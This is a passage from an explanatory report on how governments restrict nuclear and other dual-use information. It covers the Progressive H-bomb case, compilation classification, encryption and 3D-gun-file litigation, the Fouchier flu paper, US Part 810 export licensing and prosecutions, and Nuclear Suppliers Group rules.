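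Warren offered the parties mediation, as the Federation of American Scientists had suggested. Two senior weapons scientists and two media representatives would have discussed deletions with them, with a lawyer or retired judge presiding. The mediation did not take place, and in late March he issued a preliminary injunction barring publication of the disputed passages until the court decided the full case.

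### Publication elsewhere

The injunction lasted about six months. During that time, Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a Livermore report on the shelves of the Los Alamos library that contained detailed information on hydrogen bombs. The magazine cited this report and a second one as proof that the information was already public. The government replied that it had declassified both reports by mistake. On 15 June Warren agreed that the mistake had not put them in the public domain, and the magazine appealed.

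The government also revealed information by fighting the case. In April a group of scientists at Argonne complained to Senator John Glenn that the government's court papers had tacitly confirmed that Morland was largely right, something nobody could have worked out from unclassified information. The department classified their letter. The Daily Californian, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed excerpts on 11 June and the whole letter two days later, despite a court order.

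The letter also reached Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. Hansen had once run a competition to design a hydrogen bomb, which would be won by the first person whose design the department classified. On 27 August he wrote to Senator Charles Percy describing how much he had deduced from public sources. He had not seen Morland's design, and the letter included his own, which was not as good. The department classified this letter too and obtained an order stopping The Daily Californian from printing it, but the Madison Press Connection published it on 16 September.

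The government then dropped its cases against *The Progressive* and *The Daily Californian*, saying there was nothing left to protect. The Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's 1 October entry for *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) lists the case as "dismissed", with no opinion. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

Warren's ruling is therefore a weak precedent. It was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, based on written statements, and no appeal court reviewed it. Such decisions do not bind other courts, though another judge could find this one persuasive. Because Warren found that some of the concepts were new, he also did not have to decide whether the government can suppress a compilation made entirely of public facts. Parker (2009) nevertheless writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that the opinion continues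 to provide precedent for later decisions on classification.

### How public facts can add up to a secret

The Department of Energy's current rules distinguish two ways in which unclassified facts can become Restricted Data. In "association", two or more facts combined in a specific way produce a classified statement. In "compilation", a large number of often similar facts becomes sensitive because of their selection, arrangement or completeness. If no classification guide covers a compilation, the department's classification director can decide whether it is Restricted Data.

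Ordinary government secrecy has a similar rule. For example, the NASA regulation *§ 1203.302* lets officials classify a compilation of information if it reveals a sensitive relationship that the individual items do not.

The Atomic Energy Commission once took a stricter view. In 1958 its monthly bulletin advised officials that "a compilation of unclassified information is unclassified". Quist (1991), in *Classification of Compilations of Information*, defended that view with what classifiers sometimes call the "keystone" principle, which holds that if a body of information is secret, at least one of the facts needed to complete it must be secret too. Otherwise, an adversary can piece the secret together from public facts. Quist argued that when officials discover that public facts add up to a secret, they have usually failed to classify one of those facts earlier.

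Suppose, as in an example Quist discusses, that the location of any single missile silo is public but a list of all 500 is secret. It isn't clear whether a list of 23 locations should be secret, or one of 499. If the full list matters, then under Quist's principle the government must protect enough of the individual locations that nobody can assemble it.

Quist made an exception for compilations to which an expert has added something, such as a judgment about which sources are reliable. Officials can classify such a compilation if the expert's contribution is itself secret, or becomes secret when combined with the facts. Morland's article is closer to this kind of compilation than to a simple collection, since he had to work out which clues mattered. But officials cannot control foreign experts who draw the same conclusion from the same public sources.

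Courts have sometimes accepted the compilation argument. In 1982 an appeals court let the Army withhold readiness ratings for 168 combat units, even though the ratings for a single unit were unclassified under an Army regulation. A lower court had thought withholding them was pointless, since different people could request the ratings one unit at a time. In 1978 another court let the National Security Council withhold a list of report titles, including the unclassified ones, partly because their order and dates could show foreign analysts how the government responded to events.

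These cases concerned requests for the government's own records under the Freedom of Information Act. Letting an agency withhold a list restricts speech far less than forbidding a citizen to publish one, so the cases are poor support for stopping another writer like Morland from publishing.

### Captured Iraqi documents on a government website

In 2006 the American government itself published sensitive nuclear information. That March, under pressure from Republicans in Congress, intelligence officials began posting documents captured in Iraq on a public website. The Republicans hoped volunteers would find evidence about Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes that government translators had not had time to look for.

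By the autumn the collection included about a dozen documents on Iraq's nuclear research before the 1991 Gulf War. The New York Times reported on 3 November that experts who had seen them thought they went beyond what was available elsewhere on the internet. IAEA officials had complained privately to the Americans. The US government closed the website the night before the article appeared, after the newspaper asked about it.

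Some of the nuclear documents had been online since September, and closing the site could not remove copies people had already made. Although Iraq never finished a bomb, the documents might still have saved another programme some work, for the reason Warren gave about blind alleys. No public evidence shows that any programme used them.

### What export law leaves uncontrolled

The US Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, cover dual-use goods and related technology. They exempt unclassified technology that is "published", meaning that the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. It may be in a library, in a publication that anyone can subscribe to, at a conference open to the interested public, or on a public website. The exemption also covers a manuscript that an author sends to a foreign colleague or journal reviewer, provided the author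 intends to make the work public if the journal accepts it.

These regulations don't cover published technology. An engineer can email a published paper to a colleague in another country, and explaining it to a foreign student in an American laboratory doesn't count as a deemed export. However, the exemption applies only to unclassified technology, so it excludes Restricted Data.

A separate exemption covers "fundamental research" in science, engineering and mathematics. The results must be the kind that researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. A university team that lets a sponsor veto publication can therefore lose the exemption, even if the subject is harmless.

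The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) guidelines contain similar exemptions. Their controls on technology do not apply to information "in the public domain", meaning available without restrictions on further dissemination, or to "basic scientific research". The second exemption is narrower than the American one because it covers only work done mainly to understand fundamental principles and not aimed primarily at a practical goal. Applied research at an American university can be "fundamental" if the results are open, but it might not be "basic" under the NSG definition.

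The American approach comes largely from National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in September 1985. In the early 1980s officials worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring military technology from American universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that open scientific communication accounted for only a small part of the problem. The directive made it policy to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded research, the government was to classify it.

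The directive therefore leaves little room for a category of research that is unclassified but too sensitive to publish, which gives scientists a fairly clear rule. The Bush administration confirmed in November 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, that the policy still applied. But the directive allows restrictions set by law, including those in the Atomic Energy Act. A later president could also replace the directive, and it depends on officials recognising dangerous research early enough to classify it.

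### Encryption code as speech

The exemption has been hardest to apply to information, such as computer code, that can carry out a task as well as explain it. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. In 1992 the State Department, which classed encryption software as a munition, told him he needed a licence.

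Bernstein sued in 1995. Marilyn Hall Patel, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech under the First Amendment. That December she held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. By then the government had decided to move most encryption controls to the Commerce Department. The department's new rules let people export a printed book of encryption code but generally required a licence to send the same code abroad electronically. Patel ruled against these rules too in 1997, and in May 1999 a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one.

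The appeals ruling covered source code but did not address the machine-readable version that a computer runs. In September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, allowing people to post public encryption source code online after notifying officials. The case ended in 2003 without a final appeals ruling. Mark and Scher (2025) therefore warn in *Governing AI R&D* that the decision is not binding precedent.

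Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, though it left room for the government to regulate what the code does. The same question now arises for AI model weights that anyone can download. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether they are speech.

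The government distinguished a disk from a book because someone with a disk could run the program immediately. But anyone willing to type or scan the printed pages could produce the same program, so the distinction slowed people down without keeping the knowledge from them. By the late 1990s, strong encryption was also available from foreign suppliers.

### Files for printing guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted files for 3D printing a plastic pistol. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times within days. The State Department told the group to take the files down while it decided whether they were subject to its arms export rules. The group complied, but copies had already spread to other websites.

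The arms rules exempted information in the public domain, and the dispute was over who could put information there. The State Department maintained that posting the files was itself an export that might need a licence. Under that reading, the exemption protects people who pass on what others have published but not the first person to publish it. Otherwise, anyone can remove the need for a licence by putting the information online.

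Defense Distributed sued in 2015. A judge in Texas refused to block the government's controls while the case continued, and in September 2016 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit upheld that decision by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that nobody could undo the files' publication if the group later lost, but the group could still publish them if it later won. Like Warren, the majority compared the possible mistakes without settling the free-speech question. The third judge wrote a long dissent arguing that the restriction was probably an unconstitutional prior restraint.

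In 2018 the government changed its position and agreed in a settlement to let the group publish its files. Several states sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle, Robert Lasnik, blocked the change hours before the planned release. In November 2019 he set the government's decision aside because officials had not properly explained it, so he did not have to rule on the First Amendment question.

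In January 2020 the government announced that it would move most non-military firearms from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's. The Commerce Department's broader exemption would have freed the files from control as soon as someone posted them, so the department wrote an exception to it. Files posted online remain under control if they are ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to use in making a gun or its frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism. Another Seattle judge blocked the transfer of the files in March 2020, but the Ninth Circuit lifted that order in April 2021, ruling that Congress had not allowed courts to review this kind of decision.

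The exception depends on the form of the information as well as its subject. Someone may generally publish a written explanation of how a gun works, but may need a licence to post a file that a machine can run directly. This distinction is sensible because a ready-to-use file can replace some of the skill a person would otherwise need. But the copies that people downloaded in 2013 cannot be recovered.

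### A licence to publish a flu paper

In 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, created a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. The US National Institutes of Health had funded the work, but nobody had classified it. That December an American advisory board recommended that journals leave important details out of Fouchier's paper and a similar one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin. The recommendation was not binding, and in March 2012 the board changed its mind and supported publication of revised versions.

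The Dutch government had meanwhile told Fouchier that he needed an export licence before sending his revised paper to the American journal Science. It relied on the European Union's dual-use regulation, which controls technology related to dangerous pathogens. Much like the NSG guidelines, the regulation exempts public information and basic scientific research. Fouchier objected but applied in April 2012. The government granted the licence within days, and Science published the paper on 22 June. Kawaoka's paper had already appeared in Nature in May, without an export licence from the American government.

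Erasmus challenged the requirement in court because it might apply to future papers. In September 2013 a Dutch district court sided with the government. It found that Fouchier's research was not "basic" because it had a practical aim, making the virus transmissible through the air. It also found that the information was not yet in the public domain, since the purpose of sending the paper was to publish it for the first time.

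The second finding could apply to almost any new paper on a controlled subject. Under the American rules, an author's intention to publish can be enough to exempt a manuscript sent to a journal, but under the Dutch court's reading, the exemption would begin only once the paper was published. If a government must approve a paper before a foreign journal sees it, that government can delay or stop publication without classifying the research.

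Erasmus appealed, and in July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside on procedural grounds. The court held that Erasmus had no remaining interest in the dispute because Fouchier had received his licence, so it did not decide whether he had needed one. The decision left it unsettled whether Dutch scientists working on controlled subjects must ask permission before submitting a paper abroad.

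## How the United States licenses the transfer of technology and expertise

Much valuable nuclear know-how, such as a reactor company's drawings, test results and operating experience, is neither classified nor public. Four federal agencies license exports of nuclear know-how and equipment, each under its own rules.

| Agency | Rules | What they cover | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Part 810 | Unclassified nuclear technology and assistance | Advising a foreign company on reactor design |
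| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Part 110 | Nuclear equipment and material | Shipping a reactor component |
| Department of Commerce | Export Administration Regulations | Dual-use goods, software and technology | Explaining how to make an advanced machine tool |
| Department of State | International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) | Military goods, technical data and services | Sharing data from a military drone project |

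The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the export of a reactor component, while the Department of Energy authorises an American company to explain how to make one. *Nuclear Commerce* (2014), a Government Accountability Office audit, reports that the NRC can license reactor components and enriched uranium only if the buyer's country has a "123 agreement" on civil nuclear cooperation with the United States or a supply agreement involving the IAEA. Under Part 810, the department's rules for sharing know-how, a 123 agreement is usually one factor in the decision. Know-how can therefore reach a country before the hardware legally could, and companies often apply under Part 810 first when they enter a new market. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 also requires the NRC to tell Congress when it issues certain export licences for specific countries, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025).

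Companies usually prefer to stay out of ITAR, the State Department's system for military items. The State Department decided that ITAR did not apply to a ship reactor being developed by the American company Tesser Atomics, which welcomed the decision because it made international cooperation possible (World Nuclear News, *Tesser maritime technology placed under civil nuclear export rules*, 2026).

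### What counts as nuclear assistance

Part 810 implements a section of the Atomic Energy Act that bars people from helping to produce plutonium or enriched uranium abroad, directly or indirectly, without authorisation. The government interprets "indirectly" broadly. Power reactors produce plutonium as they run, so helping a foreign company design or operate one counts as indirect help even if nobody plans to extract the plutonium. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that maintains nuclear weapons and works against proliferation, administers Part 810.

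The rules apply to anyone under American jurisdiction, wherever they work, and to the contractors and subsidiaries they control. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* says that the rules exclude uranium mining and milling but cover the later steps in making fuel, as well as reactors and reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. At a power station, the rules cover technology for the reactor and its cooling system but not for the diesel generators or the switchyard. Assistance need not involve documents; the department's *Part 810 Conference* page says it can include "the transfer of knowledge and expertise".

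Part 810 exempts public information, but not always a company's analysis of it. An engineer can give a foreign customer a seminar based on documents in the NRC's public database, but the seminar may need authorisation if the engineer adds an unpublished analysis of those documents. This matters commercially because customers usually pay consultants for their analysis, not just for public information.

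Marketing has caused particular confusion. Customers want technical detail before they commit to buying a reactor, and one company told GAO that it had waited two years for permission to disclose information it needed for a marketing activity. The Department of Energy now says that marketing discussions fall under Part 810 if they involve non-public controlled technology. Asking the customer to sign a non-disclosure agreement may indicate that a discussion involves such technology, though the agreement might protect only prices.

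### General and specific authorisation

A general authorisation is a standing permission that a company can use without applying, though it must usually report to the department within 30 days of starting the work. It covers most reactor technology going to destinations on an approved list, which includes Japan, France, Canada and Kazakhstan. When choosing destinations, the department considers whether a country has a 123 agreement, how good its non-proliferation record is and how much nuclear trade it does with the United States. Energy Secretary Chris Wright added Thailand in April 2026, bringing the list to 51 destinations, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

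Before 2015, the department listed the countries for which companies needed specific authorisation, 77 of them by 2014, and companies could generally send reactor technology anywhere else. The list now names the countries to which they can generally send it, and a country is added only after a decision to include it.

Other general authorisations cover specific activities. Under eCFR's *§ 810.6 Generally authorized activities*, a company can help a safeguarded foreign plant in a radiological emergency if it notifies the department in advance and the department doesn't object within 48 hours. Advice on the safe operation of an existing foreign reactor needs written approval, which the department aims to give within 45 days.

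Work that has no general authorisation needs a specific one. Help with enrichment, reprocessing, heavy water or plutonium fuel always needs specific authorisation, even for a close ally. Under eCFR's *§ 810.9 Grant of specific authorization*, the Secretary of Energy approves an application if the activity "will not be inimical to the interest of the United States". The State Department must agree, and the Secretary must consult the NRC and the Departments of Commerce and Defense. They consider whether the country is complying with the NPT and has accepted IAEA safeguards, how much the technology would add to its abilities, and whether it could get something comparable elsewhere.

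The United States can reasonably consider other suppliers when it decides whether to allow a sale, because if a foreign competitor makes the sale instead, American companies lose business and the refusal may prevent nothing. But if every supplier country reasoned this way, their controls would all become as loose as those of the least careful one.

The State Department also wants the foreign government to promise that it will use the technology only for peaceful purposes and won't pass it on without American consent. GAO found that neither the Act's section on foreign nuclear assistance nor Part 810 required these assurances for every export, but the State Department would not agree to an application without them. For enrichment technology, the regulations do require written assurances. The recipient must also accept the technology under conditions that don't allow it to copy the plant without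 permission, so that it can run the plant without learning how to build another. The plant must not produce highly enriched uranium.

No authorisation covers work that a person knows, or has reason to know, is meant to help someone design, make or test a nuclear explosive, even if the destination is on the approved list (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022).

### How long permission takes

GAO examined all 89 specific authorisations that the department granted from 2008 to 2013. The department's initial review took a median of 71 days, review by other agencies took 105 days, and the final review and Secretary's decision took 125 days. The department missed its 30-day target for each of the first two stages in about 90% or more of cases.

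Foreign governments caused some of the delay. The other agencies took 645 days to review a company's application to export a computer program to a Chinese university for teaching and research, mainly because China was slow to provide assurances. An application to send fuel specifications to Russia stalled after Russia's 2008 war with Georgia. In 2010, the State Department partly addressed the problem by agreeing on standard wording for assurances with the United Arab Emirates, so that officials didn't have to negotiate each one separately.

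The Nuclear Energy Institute's *New Study Calls for Reforms to Speed Up Nuclear Exports* reported that a specific authorisation took an average of 130 days in the 1990s and almost 400 days by the time of the study. In fiscal 2019 the average was nine months, according to Morgan Lewis' *NNSA Issues Part 810 Report to Congress for FY 2019* (2020). That year the Secretary of Energy approved 24 applications and denied four, applicants withdrew 15, and the department returned five without acting on them. Morgan Lewis' *NNSA Issues Part 810 Report to Congress for FY 2020* (2021) gave the same average for the following year and noted that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence also had to review applications for some destinations, including China and Russia.

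In May 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14299 (Federal Register, 2025), which requires the Energy Secretary to approve or deny each request within 30 days. But the 30 days begin only when the application is complete and the department has finished its required analysis, and they pause while officials wait for the State Department's agreement or a foreign government's assurances. The deadline therefore excludes much of the delay that GAO found. It could still shorten the final review, which used to be the slowest stage.

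### Exports that never leave the country

An employer who hires a foreign national makes a deemed export to that person's country only by disclosing controlled technology to them. American citizens, permanent residents and people with asylum or refugee status don't count as foreign nationals for this purpose.

When a person has more than one nationality, the Department of Energy considers all of them. For a citizen of both France and Iran, France's place on the approved list is therefore not enough. The Commerce Department considers only the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so the same employee can need a licence from one agency but not the other.

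Under Part 810, foreign staff at NRC-licensed facilities, including nuclear power stations, need no specific authorisation for most technology if they work lawfully for an American employer, sign a confidentiality agreement and have passed the checks for unescorted access to the site. The employer must also report to the Department of Energy. This exception was added in 2015 to address a complaint that GAO recorded in 2014. An Indian engineer at an American nuclear plant needed a specific authorisation to do the whole job, but it took 14 months and the engineer left before it arrived.

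Nationality is an imperfect guide to risk. An engineer who gets a green card can then receive the technology, even if their loyalties and contacts abroad haven't changed. But employers can check nationality, and a rule based on loyalty would be much harder to apply fairly.

### The catch-all rule

The Commerce Department publishes a list of dual-use items and the reasons for controlling them. But a weapons programme also uses industrial goods and software that are too common to list. A catch-all rule requires a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows the buyer will use it for nuclear explosives or certain other sensitive nuclear work. Under the regulations, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't escape the rule by ignoring obvious warning signs. The department can also tell a company that a particular sale needs a licence, or publish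 the names of buyers that exporters need a licence to supply.

The regulations also generally require Americans to have a licence to support a foreign nuclear weapons programme, even when their help involves no transfer of controlled products.

The rule works best when a buyer is careless or already known to the government. A buyer who invents a plausible civilian project may give an honest exporter no reason to apply for a licence. The catch-all for goods and technology also does not apply to published information.

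### One company under four sets of rules

Suppose a company called Lakeshore designs power reactors in Ohio. It hires an Indian engineer on a work visa and answers emails from a Czech utility that might buy a reactor.

Lakeshore doesn't need permission to hire the engineer or to start her on the building that houses the diesel generators. Giving her the reactor's unpublished design files would be a deemed export to India. India was not on the approved list in September 2025, as eCFR's *Appendix A to Part 810* shows, so Lakeshore would need a specific authorisation. The exception for power station staff doesn't apply, because she works in a design office.

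The Czech Republic is on the list, so when the utility asks how the reactor's coolant pumps behave, Lakeshore can answer at once and report the work to the Department of Energy within 30 days. But if someone copies the Indian engineer into the reply, it is also a deemed export to India.

If the utility then orders a pump, Lakeshore needs an NRC licence under Part 110 to ship it. If the utility asks about the machine tool that makes the pump's parts, Lakeshore has to check the Commerce Department's list, and whether it needs a licence to reply depends on the tool and the destination. To answer a question about how to enrich the fuel, Lakeshore would need a specific authorisation from the Department of Energy, even though the Czech Republic is an ally.

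Lakeshore also has a military contract for a spacecraft reactor with a similar pump. An employee might attach a drawing from that project because it answers the utility's question better. That drawing could be ITAR technical data, and sending it would need State Department approval.

Finally, the utility asks Lakeshore to send ordinary laboratory software to a partner in another country, and Lakeshore learns that the partner works on nuclear weapons. The software isn't on any list, but the catch-all rule now requires a licence, which the Commerce Department would almost certainly refuse.

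### Penalties and prosecutions

A wilful violation of Part 810 can bring up to ten years in prison, or life if the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. For a long time the department had few ways to punish less serious violations. GAO found in 2014 that the department had never taken formal action over a violation of Part 810 and didn't know whether it could impose civil fines. Congress made clear in a 2018 law that it could, and the department issued procedures for fines in December 2022. The maximum fine was then $112,131, and it rises with inflation. Companies that report their own violations within 30 days of discovering them may pay less.

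The best-known criminal case under Part 810 involved Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, a nuclear engineer. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) Office of the Inspector General (2024) describes Ho as a consultant to China General Nuclear Power, a state-controlled company, and the owner of an American company, Energy Technology International. In April 2016 prosecutors charged Ho and both companies with conspiring to help produce nuclear material outside the United States without authorisation. According to Courthouse News, prosecutors said that Ho and the Chinese company arranged payments and travel to China for American experts. At least one expert worked for the TVA, a government-owned power company.

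Ho pleaded guilty in January 2017. That August, a judge in Tennessee sentenced him to 24 months in prison and a year of supervised release, and fined him $20,000 (Department of Justice, *U.S. Nuclear Engineer Sentenced to 24 Months in Prison*). He had faced up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors dropped the remaining charges under the plea agreement (King's College London, *US engineer sentenced in nuclear espionage case*). CNN (2017) called the prosecution rare.

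Ho was a naturalised American citizen, so an American company could have shared its reactor technology with Ho without making a deemed export. Ho's offence was organising help for a foreign programme. The case also provides little evidence about whether Part 810 keeps countries from getting nuclear weapons, since China had already had them for half a century.

The same judge, Thomas Varlan, had earlier sentenced John Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee, under the arms export law that ITAR implements. Roth was working on an Air Force contract to develop plasma devices for controlling drones, and he let two graduate research assistants, one from China and one from Iran, see restricted technical data. Physics Today's *Arms export law breaker to get prison sentence* (2009) reports that he also disclosed some of the research in lectures in China. A jury convicted Roth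 on all 18 counts in 2008, and Varlan sentenced him to four years in prison. Fox News' *Ex-Professor Gets 4 Years for Passing U.S. Military Secrets* reported that the government had never before used this law against a university researcher for sharing data instead of hardware.

Roth argued on appeal that he had not known the law or intended to break it. The Sixth Circuit rejected the appeal, Courthouse News reported. Roth's work was unrelated to nuclear weapons, but the case showed other researchers that supervising a student could be a criminal export.

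A more recent case is more closely connected to weapons. In July 2025 the Justice Department announced that Cadence Design Systems, a California company that makes software and hardware for designing computer chips, had agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls. It had sold its products to China's National University of Defense Technology without the necessary licences. The Commerce Department had restricted sales to the university in 2015 because it believed the university's supercomputers supported work on nuclear explosives. Cadence agreed to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties.

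### What officials cannot see

Ho's case involved flights and payments, Roth's involved a government contract, and Cadence's involved a series of sales, all of which leave records. A conversation in a laboratory or a remark after a lecture usually leaves none, and emails are stored only on systems that officials have no routine reason to search. Prosecutors are therefore more likely to catch people who are paid for their help than people who give it casually, and nobody knows how many illegal transfers go unnoticed.

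The Department of Energy relies heavily on companies to report their own activities, though a company that deliberately breaks the rules is unlikely to report it. In 2014 GAO found that NNSA officials read every report but analysed fewer than 10% in depth, and had no set method for choosing which ones. The officials also used information from intelligence agencies, national laboratories and embassies. Two people worked full-time on Part 810 authorisations, and six others worked on them alongside other duties.

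Unclear rules may have made the problem worse. A company representative told GAO that it could be safer not to ask the department about an activity when the rules were unclear. An official might tell the company to wait for authorisation, but if it went ahead without asking, it could later argue that the regulation was vague. The department has since published guidance, and it told GAO that its online licensing system, e810, would record inquiries automatically. Better records should help officials give more consistent advice, but they won't help the department detect conversations that nobody reports.

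Licensing probably affects institutions more than it affects individuals acting secretly. A reactor company has a business to protect, which gives it good reason to stop its engineers from answering certain questions, and it has lawyers and training programmes to help. A retired engineer working alone may know just as much but has fewer restraints.

### The complaint about lost trade

American companies say that slow licensing loses them business to competitors from Russia, France, South Korea and Japan. One exporter told GAO that Chinese clients had advised it not to bid if the bid would need a specific authorisation. Companies also said that waits were unpredictable, and that they could plan around a long wait if they knew how long it would be. A university official said that Part 810 made it harder to recruit foreign students and teachers.

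The size of these costs is uncertain. The American share of world nuclear exports fell between 1994 and 2008, and licensing may have contributed. But some foreign competitors were state-owned or had generous government support, and faster paperwork would not have removed that advantage. Trade also continued under the licensing system. In 2014 the Department of Energy put generally authorised business at $2 billion to $3 billion a year, and specifically authorised deals since 2009 at $13.6 billion or more.

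The Department of Energy defended the controls in its proposal for the 2015 rules, saying that Part 810 enables peaceful nuclear commerce by helping to ensure that recipients don't use American technology for other purposes. The government has also loosened the system for countries it trusts. Besides setting the 30-day deadline, the 2025 order told the State Department to pursue at least 20 new 123 agreements by the end of the 120th Congress, in January 2029.

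Easing the rules for trusted countries makes sense if it gives officials more time to examine risky applications, but less so if the wish to sell reactors influences which countries they trust. When deciding which countries to put on the approved list, officials already consider, among other things, how much nuclear trade a country does with the United States, although a high volume of trade doesn't necessarily mean a country is safe.

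## Common rules among supplier countries

American licensing cannot stop a German company from selling enrichment technology. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with reactors and also with enrichment and reprocessing technology, which the United States would not let its own companies sell.

Supplier countries have tried to stop undercutting one another by agreeing to apply the same export conditions. They have built up these rules in stages since 1970, and only some are law.

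| Rules | Who has to follow them | Do they cover know-how? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article I | The five nuclear powers the treaty recognises | Yes, as help with making weapons | Binding |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article III.2 | All members | No | Binding |
| Zangger Committee understandings | 39 member countries | No | None, except through national law |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines | 48 member countries | Yes, if it relates to a listed item | None, except through national law |
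| Security Council Resolution 1540 | All countries | Yes, in general terms | Binding |

### What the treaty asks of exporters

In Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China promise not to give anyone nuclear weapons and not to help any other country make them "in any way", which is broad enough to include advice. Only these five countries make that promise. The other members promise in Article II not to seek or receive such help, but no article expressly forbids them to give it.

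Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars every member from exporting nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, to a country without nuclear weapons unless IAEA safeguards will apply to the material. Tropepi (2026), speaking for the chair of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi*, pointed out that this article does not cover technology, such as reactor design information. It also does not cover dual-use equipment.

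The treaty's rule on exports does not mention information, but Article IV commits members to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and "scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses.

Governments have argued about Article IV for decades. Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann (2025), in *Non-proliferation, nuclear technology and peaceful uses*, describe the main positions. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries, say that restrictions on peaceful nuclear trade are discriminatory and inconsistent with the article. The United States has replied that the right to nuclear technology is conditional and that a supplier may first judge whether a sale fits the treaty's aims. France once took a middle position, arguing that the right covers only non-sensitive technology.

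### The Zangger Committee's list

The treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared", so exporters could have read the phrase to suit their own industries. Between 1971 and 1974, fifteen supplier countries met informally in Vienna under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger, to agree on a meaning. According to the Zangger Committee (2026), they also wanted conditions that would keep commercial competition fair.

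The members of the Zangger Committee agreed in 1972 on two memoranda, one listing nuclear materials and the other plants and equipment. Together they became known as the "trigger list", because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards. A buyer outside the NPT must promise not to use the export for nuclear explosives, accept safeguards on it and on the material it produces, and re-export it only on similar terms. The committee still updates the list, most recently in November 2025. Its decisions are not legally binding, and each member applies them through its own export laws.

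These conditions apply only to the exported item, not to the whole country. A government outside the treaty could buy a reactor under safeguards, train its engineers on it, and use their knowledge in a second plant that inspectors would not visit.

### How the Nuclear Suppliers Group works

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes and that used heavy water from the United States. The next year Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany began meeting in London. Because this group was outside the NPT, it could include France, a major exporter that the Zangger Committee could not include because France had not joined the treaty.

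According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's (NSG) own history, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), the group published its first guidelines in 1978 and was then inactive until 1991. After that year's Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret weapons programme. Iraq had bought dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover and used them to build equipment that was covered.

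In 1992 the group met in Warsaw and added a second list, for dual-use items. It now has separate rules for each:

- The trigger list covers nuclear material, equipment made especially for nuclear use, and the related technology. Before approving an export, a supplier needs formal assurances from the buyer's government. Since 1992, a country without nuclear weapons must also have "full-scope" safeguards, which apply to all its nuclear activities and not just to the imported item.
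- The dual-use list covers goods and technology with other industrial uses that could make a major contribution to a weapons programme. Members should refuse an export if it is for nuclear explosives or for a fuel-cycle plant outside safeguards, or if the risk of diversion to either is unacceptable.

Full-scope safeguards partly closed the gap in the Zangger conditions. A second plant would also have to be open to inspectors, but only if the government declared it or the inspectors found it. In 1994 the group added a principle that a supplier should refuse any export it believes would contribute to proliferation, even if the buyer has joined the NPT and meets every other condition. In 2004 it adopted a catch-all rule for unlisted items, similar to the American one.

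At the 1992 meeting, members also set up a system of denial notices to stop a buyer refused by one country from simply trying another. Suppose Britain refuses to license a dual-use machine for a suspicious buyer. It notifies the other members, and if the buyer then asks a German company for the same machine, Germany is expected to consult Britain before approving the sale. Germany can still approve it, but its officials will know about Britain's refusal, which they might otherwise never have heard of.

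The Nuclear Suppliers Group leaves export licensing to its members and has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes its documents, the United States runs the information-sharing system, and Germany hosts the website. Decisions require consensus, so any of the 48 member governments can block a change.

Members say they rarely refuse exports to NPT countries, and that almost all refusals have involved countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards. If that is right, it weakens the complaint, reported by Maletta and colleagues, that the group is a "cartel" keeping technology from poorer countries. But outsiders cannot easily check the members' claim because the group's discussions are confidential. A count of refusals would also miss buyers who never applied because they expected to be turned down.

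### Which know-how the group controls

The NSG ties its definition of technology to the items on its lists. Technology may be technical data, such as drawings and manuals, or technical assistance, which includes training, consulting and passing on working knowledge. In principle, the definition therefore covers tacit knowledge as well as documents.

Under the group's guidelines, which the South African government reproduced in its official gazette, technology directly associated with a trigger-list item should receive "as great a degree of scrutiny and control as will the item itself", but only "to the extent permitted by national legislation". A country whose constitution strongly protects speech may therefore control less than its neighbours and still follow the guidelines.

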